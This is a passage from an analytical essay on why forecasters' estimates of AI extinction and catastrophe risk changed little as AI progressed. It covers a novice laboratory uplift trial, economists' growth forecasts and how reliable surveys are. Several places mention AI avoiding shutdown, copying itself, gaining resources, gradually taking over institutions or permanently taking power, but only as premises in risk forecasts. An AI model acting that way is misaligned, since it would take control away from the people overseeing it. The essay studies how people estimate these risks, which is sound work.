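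Novices with only the internet did about half as well in the trial as the median forecaster had expected, which is a reason to lower estimates of the risk from untrained people even in a world without language models. Some of the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% may therefore reflect a lower opinion of novices, and the survey can't separate this from a lower opinion of AI.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that the result suggested a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from test scores. But Righetti warned that the trial directly covered only novices doing laboratory work, and not other threats such as AI helping teams of experts design new weapons. It might also underestimate how much AI could help novices outside the trial, because many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an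 image to a model.

The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up to the XPT had said that demonstrations of danger would affect them more than test scores would. The outbreak forecasts are consistent with that, since a result closely connected to harm changed some people's estimates within months. But the result was reassuring and the change was modest. These forecasts don't show that the same people would raise their estimates as readily after an alarming result. They also don't show how anyone would revise an estimate of AI catastrophe this century, which, to count, would have to kill about 8,000 times as many people as the smallest outbreak that counted here.

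### If a later trial finds more help

The forecasters also estimated outbreak risk in case a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models had an alarming result. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%. These are predictions of how they would react, like the experts' earlier 1.5% estimate of the risk if AI matched the virologists, and nobody has yet been able to check them.

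The forecasters thought such a result was unlikely. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, one more success would change the rate by about the width of that range. The forecasters seem to have started from the 2025 result and added a little for progress.

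That may be too little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a joint analysis by SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND. The team read the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models no longer made several of the most important mistakes and coped better with badly written questions.

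This weakens the explanation that novices in the trial failed only because they lacked practical skills that no text could teach. If wrong advice was part of the problem, better models could help more, although correct advice wouldn't guarantee success in the laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and commits the organisation to repeating it. The forecasters' risk estimates are for 2028, when the models used in the trial will be about three years old.

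## What could explain how risk estimates responded

Superforecasters now seem to expect faster AI progress than they did in 2022, but no survey shows a matching rise in their estimates of AI extinction or catastrophe. There are five main explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Slow progress was never the main reason for low estimates | People who come to expect faster progress raise their risk estimates only a little, and give the same other reasons as before |
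| Forecasters now rely on slow effects instead of slow progress | Forecasts of AI's abilities speed up, while forecasts of economic and social change hardly move |
| Forecasters change their minds too little | Estimates rise by less than the same people's earlier answers imply |
| Benchmark scores are weak evidence of danger | High scores change estimates little, but dangerous behaviour changes them a lot |
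| Surveys measure small risks too badly to detect a change | Answers depend more on the wording and the sample than on news about AI |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For the skeptics who wrote down their reasons in 2023, the evidence best supports the view that slow progress was never their main reason. Many other forecasters expect AI's effects on the world to lag far behind its abilities. It is harder to tell whether forecasters are also changing their minds too little, because nobody has asked the same people the 2022 questions about extinction again.

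### Slow progress was never the main reason

In its 2023 follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute listed four main sources of disagreement. Only one was about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant area. A skeptic who was wrong about that could still doubt that AI would develop dangerous goals, that it could kill everyone, or that society would fail to respond.

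*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates about AI risk on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* and also traces disagreement about existential risk to beliefs about something other than pace. It finds that the dispute comes from different beliefs about cause and effect, particularly about whether people can design a complex system to behave as intended or whether unplanned behaviour will emerge from it, a question that faster progress doesn't settle. Podcast guests tend to be well-known people with strong opinions, though, so their disagreements may not be typical.

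Some low estimates of AI risk may depend little on views about AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%, and the median expert put it at 20%. Someone who thinks the world is generally good at surviving shocks will give a low estimate for AI however fast it improves. But the estimates could also be correlated because people expect AI to make biological or nuclear disasters more likely.

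This explanation works less well for people who have never studied the arguments for concern, because they can't have rejected arguments they didn't know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. Their ignorance may explain their lack of worry, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who don't believe in a danger have little reason to read about it. Either way, ignorance doesn't explain the 2023 skeptics, who had studied the other side's case in detail.

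A stronger objection is that the XPT superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. That effect seems large if beliefs about when AGI will arrive are only a minor reason for disagreement. The best reply is that an assumption can greatly change one person's estimate without being the reason they disagree with someone else.

### Multiplying a risk and explaining a disagreement

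Suppose Dan and Eva both give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving this century:

- Dan puts the risk of extinction at 0.11% if it arrives and 0.01% if it doesn't, so his overall estimate is 0.1%.
- Eva puts the risk at 27.5% if it arrives and 2.5% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is 25%.

Both sides think powerful AI makes extinction 11 times as likely. They also agree on how likely powerful AI is to arrive, so its arrival explains none of the gap between their risk estimates. If both became certain it would arrive, the gap would grow from 24.9 to 27.4 percentage points.

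Comparing one person's risk estimates with and without a premise shows how much the premise multiplies the risk. We can measure how much it explains a disagreement by giving both people the same probability for the premise and seeing how much of the gap remains. The XPT's superforecasters gave much higher risk estimates when they assumed AGI by 2070, but giving them the experts' probability of AGI would have closed less than 4% of the gap between the two groups. The 2023 groups gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, so that premise could explain even less of their disagreement.

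The same distinction applies to evidence of danger. The 2023 skeptics predicted that their risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found dangerous abilities. If the concerned group's estimate stayed at 25%, that rise would close only 0.9 points of the gap of almost 25 points between the groups, but the concerned group's estimate would go from 250 times the skeptics' estimate to 25 times.

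Karger argued that the right measure depends on what the forecast is for. A simple cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do, so a tenfold rise in the probability makes preventing it worth ten times as much. But for a government that only wants to keep the risk below 5%, a rise from 0.1% to 1% changes nothing.

### Slow effects instead of slow progress

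A forecaster can accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect the world to change slowly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours to complete.

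Participants read descriptions, similar to LEAP's, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. According to the instructions, these described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, and the average superforecaster gave it 55%.

But their forecasts for the American economy stayed close to its recent growth of 2.4% a year. These are the median forecasts of annual growth:

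| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, assuming rapid progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, assuming rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% is consistent with their views on AI. For 2025–29, their medians were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average chance they gave each scenario produces almost exactly their overall forecast:

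0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Becoming certain of rapid progress would therefore add only 0.8 points. In their written explanations, economists most often argued that new technologies take a long time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to make the economy measurably more productive. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

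Superforecasters expected especially slow adoption. Even if AI surpassed humans at most tasks by 2030, they thought people would use generative AI in only 33% of working hours in 2050, compared with the AI experts' forecast of 60%.

Karger and colleagues also measured what the economists disagreed about. They combined all the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 and split the total variance, a measure of spread, by source. Most of it came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress was accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%. So only about 2% of the disagreement between economists was about the pace of AI.

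The economists disagreed about how fast AI would progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, a 13-point difference in its probability changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. The probability of AGI explained so little of the gap in extinction estimates for the same reason.

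Merging the slow and moderate scenarios weakens the calculation, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as agreeing about pace. Two people could also imagine quite different AI systems when they read the same description. Some of what looks like disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about AI, as the researcher Cunningham had argued in 2025. But growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 points apart, so separating the two scenarios would probably not reverse the result.

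A low growth forecast also doesn't by itself justify a low estimate of catastrophic risk. Slow adoption would protect people from an AI that gains power by gradually taking over companies and governments. It would do much less against someone who uses AI to design a virus, because that doesn't require most businesses to have adopted AI. Forecasters who expect slow effects need a separate argument for why dangers of this kind are unlikely.

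### Telling a fallback from an excuse

The superforecasters expected AI's effects to be slow before they saw most of the results, which suggests that skeptics did not adopt this view as an excuse after AI beat their forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's question about economic growth produced some of the strongest disagreement outside the questions about risk. Superforecasters gave the world economy a 2% to 3% chance of growing more than 15% in a year before 2100, while AI experts gave it 25%. The experts' answers varied a lot with the wording of the question, but the superforecasters' answers were always below 4%.

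The two groups were closer on AI's abilities. For example, they expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050 and 2038 respectively. The superforecasters have therefore expected both impressive AI and an ordinary economy since 2022, and they can reasonably keep expecting both as long as nothing has refuted their view of the economy.

A skeptic whose premise fails can reasonably fall back on another reason for doubting AI risk if they have grounds for it that don't depend on that premise. The reason looks more like an excuse if it became important only when they needed it. To tell the two apart, we need to know how much weight the skeptic gave the reason before the premise failed, not just when they first mentioned it. XPT teams listed 13 arguments against an AI disaster, and a skeptic with a list that long can easily find an old reason to replace one that fails.

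Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving, and in 2026 they give it an 80% chance. If they still think such AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, their overall risk estimate should rise from 0.5% to 4%. If their overall estimate stays at 0.5%, they must have lowered the 5% to about 0.6%, offsetting the higher chance that advanced AI arrives.

Keeping the overall estimate at 0.5% could still be right if the forecaster had learned something new, such as a reliable way to control AI. But the forecaster should be able to say what it was, and should have been willing to raise the estimate if the news had been bad. A reason adopted late can still be true, so this test can show whether someone's confidence followed the evidence but can't show whether AI is safe.

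The test therefore needs a dated record of each person's probability for each premise, and a later set of answers from the same people. Good Judgment's 2023 forecasts on Carlsmith's argument provide part of this. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to the superforecasters' individual reviews and a public spreadsheet of their probabilities. If those superforecasters now expected the kind of AI the argument describes sooner, researchers could check whether their estimates for the later premises, such as AI permanently taking power from humanity, had fallen without new evidence. The XPT's closing survey could support the same test, but no such record exists for most public commentators.

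Asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds is a poor way to measure whether they did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on a joint study with an opponent. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". They rarely gave up their original theory. The XPT and its follow-up were therefore not unusual in producing little agreement, and superforecasters may be no more stubborn than academics.

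### Changing their minds too little

Forecasters might also have underreacted because they rely too much on the past. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously, which works well when the world changes slowly, as the 2023 skeptics assumed it does. The Chicago Fed survey may have encouraged this habit by displaying historical data prominently on its website. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to those figures.

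Loyalty to a group could have a similar effect. Both groups in the 2023 follow-up expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds, which meant other superforecasters for the skeptics and AI alignment researchers for the concerned participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute thought this was probably not social pressure. If people you trust change their minds, they have probably seen important evidence, and it is reasonable to take that into account. But if every superforecaster waits for the others to become worried, evidence that would have persuaded each of them separately might persuade none of them.

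Some forecasters revised their answers about AI's impact on society and about outbreak risk within months, so forecasters haven't ignored all the news. If they underreact, they probably do so most for distant events, where nobody can prove them wrong.

A small rise in risk estimates shows underreaction only if the same people's earlier answers implied a larger one. The XPT superforecasters' answers implied that their estimates should at least double if they now think AGI by 2070 is fairly likely, but the 2023 skeptics' answers implied almost no change.

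Repeated estimates from the same people would allow a different test. Forecasters who react fully to news can't predict which way their estimates will move next, because if they could, they would already have moved them. If these people's risk estimates rose slightly in survey after survey, and earlier rises predicted later ones, they would be reacting to news too slowly.

### Benchmark scores as evidence of danger

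Forecasters had little reason to change their risk estimates if the benchmarks had little to do with danger. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, a test of AI's ability to do AI research, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback. Real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A person can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think advanced AI is decades away. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who doubts that benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards machines that can do everything people can.

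This argument applies better to the 2023 skeptics than to the XPT's superforecasters. The skeptics already expected very capable AI this century, while the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was unlikely and so had more to learn from the scores.

There is now evidence more closely related to danger. OpenAI rates its models' potential for several kinds of harm, and AI Digest's forecasters had predicted how the ratings would change during 2025. The ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, which includes abilities such as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement, both rose from low to medium. The median forecasts for these changes were 60% and 65%. The forecasters had not expected the rating for biological and similar weapons to rise, partly because many of them doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help.

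These ratings are a weak form of the evidence that the 2023 skeptics said would affect their views. A medium rating for autonomy falls far short of showing that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off. A company's judgement that its model could help a novice make a weapon is also weaker than a demonstration that it does, and the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

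Skeptics who rely on the argument about benchmarks therefore have a good reason to have changed their risk estimates only slightly so far. By the same argument, they should change them more if evaluators demonstrate dangerous behaviour, because the limits of benchmarks would not be a reason to dismiss that evidence.

### Whether surveys could detect a change

People are bad at putting numbers on small risks. During their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate at least fourteenfold, to one in 70,000, without learning anything new about stings. Karger gave the correct figure as one in 50,000.

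The words people use to describe their outlook on AI can be just as misleading. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, expressed optimism about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at around 15%. Many XPT participants would have called that alarming.

A single risk estimate can also hide a change in how much someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the evidence for and against a risk separately, using two numbers. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports an outcome, and plausibility is 100% minus the share against it. If 1% of the evidence supports a disaster, 60% counts against it and the rest is unclear, belief is 1% and plausibility is 40%. Later research might cut plausibility to 5%, but a forecaster asked for one number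 might answer "about 1%" before and after.

These problems make small differences between surveys almost meaningless, but they don't show that forecasters' opinions stayed the same. They also matter much less when the same people answer the same question twice, because each person's habits with small numbers affect both answers.

Suppose researchers surveyed two separate groups of 78 superforecasters, and about two-thirds of the estimates in each group were within a factor of ten of that group's typical estimate. They could measure the change between the groups only to within a factor of about two, so they might miss a doubling of the risk estimates. If they instead asked the same 78 people twice, and chance changed most people's answers by no more than a factor of three, they could measure the average change to within about 30%, and a doubling would be easy to see.
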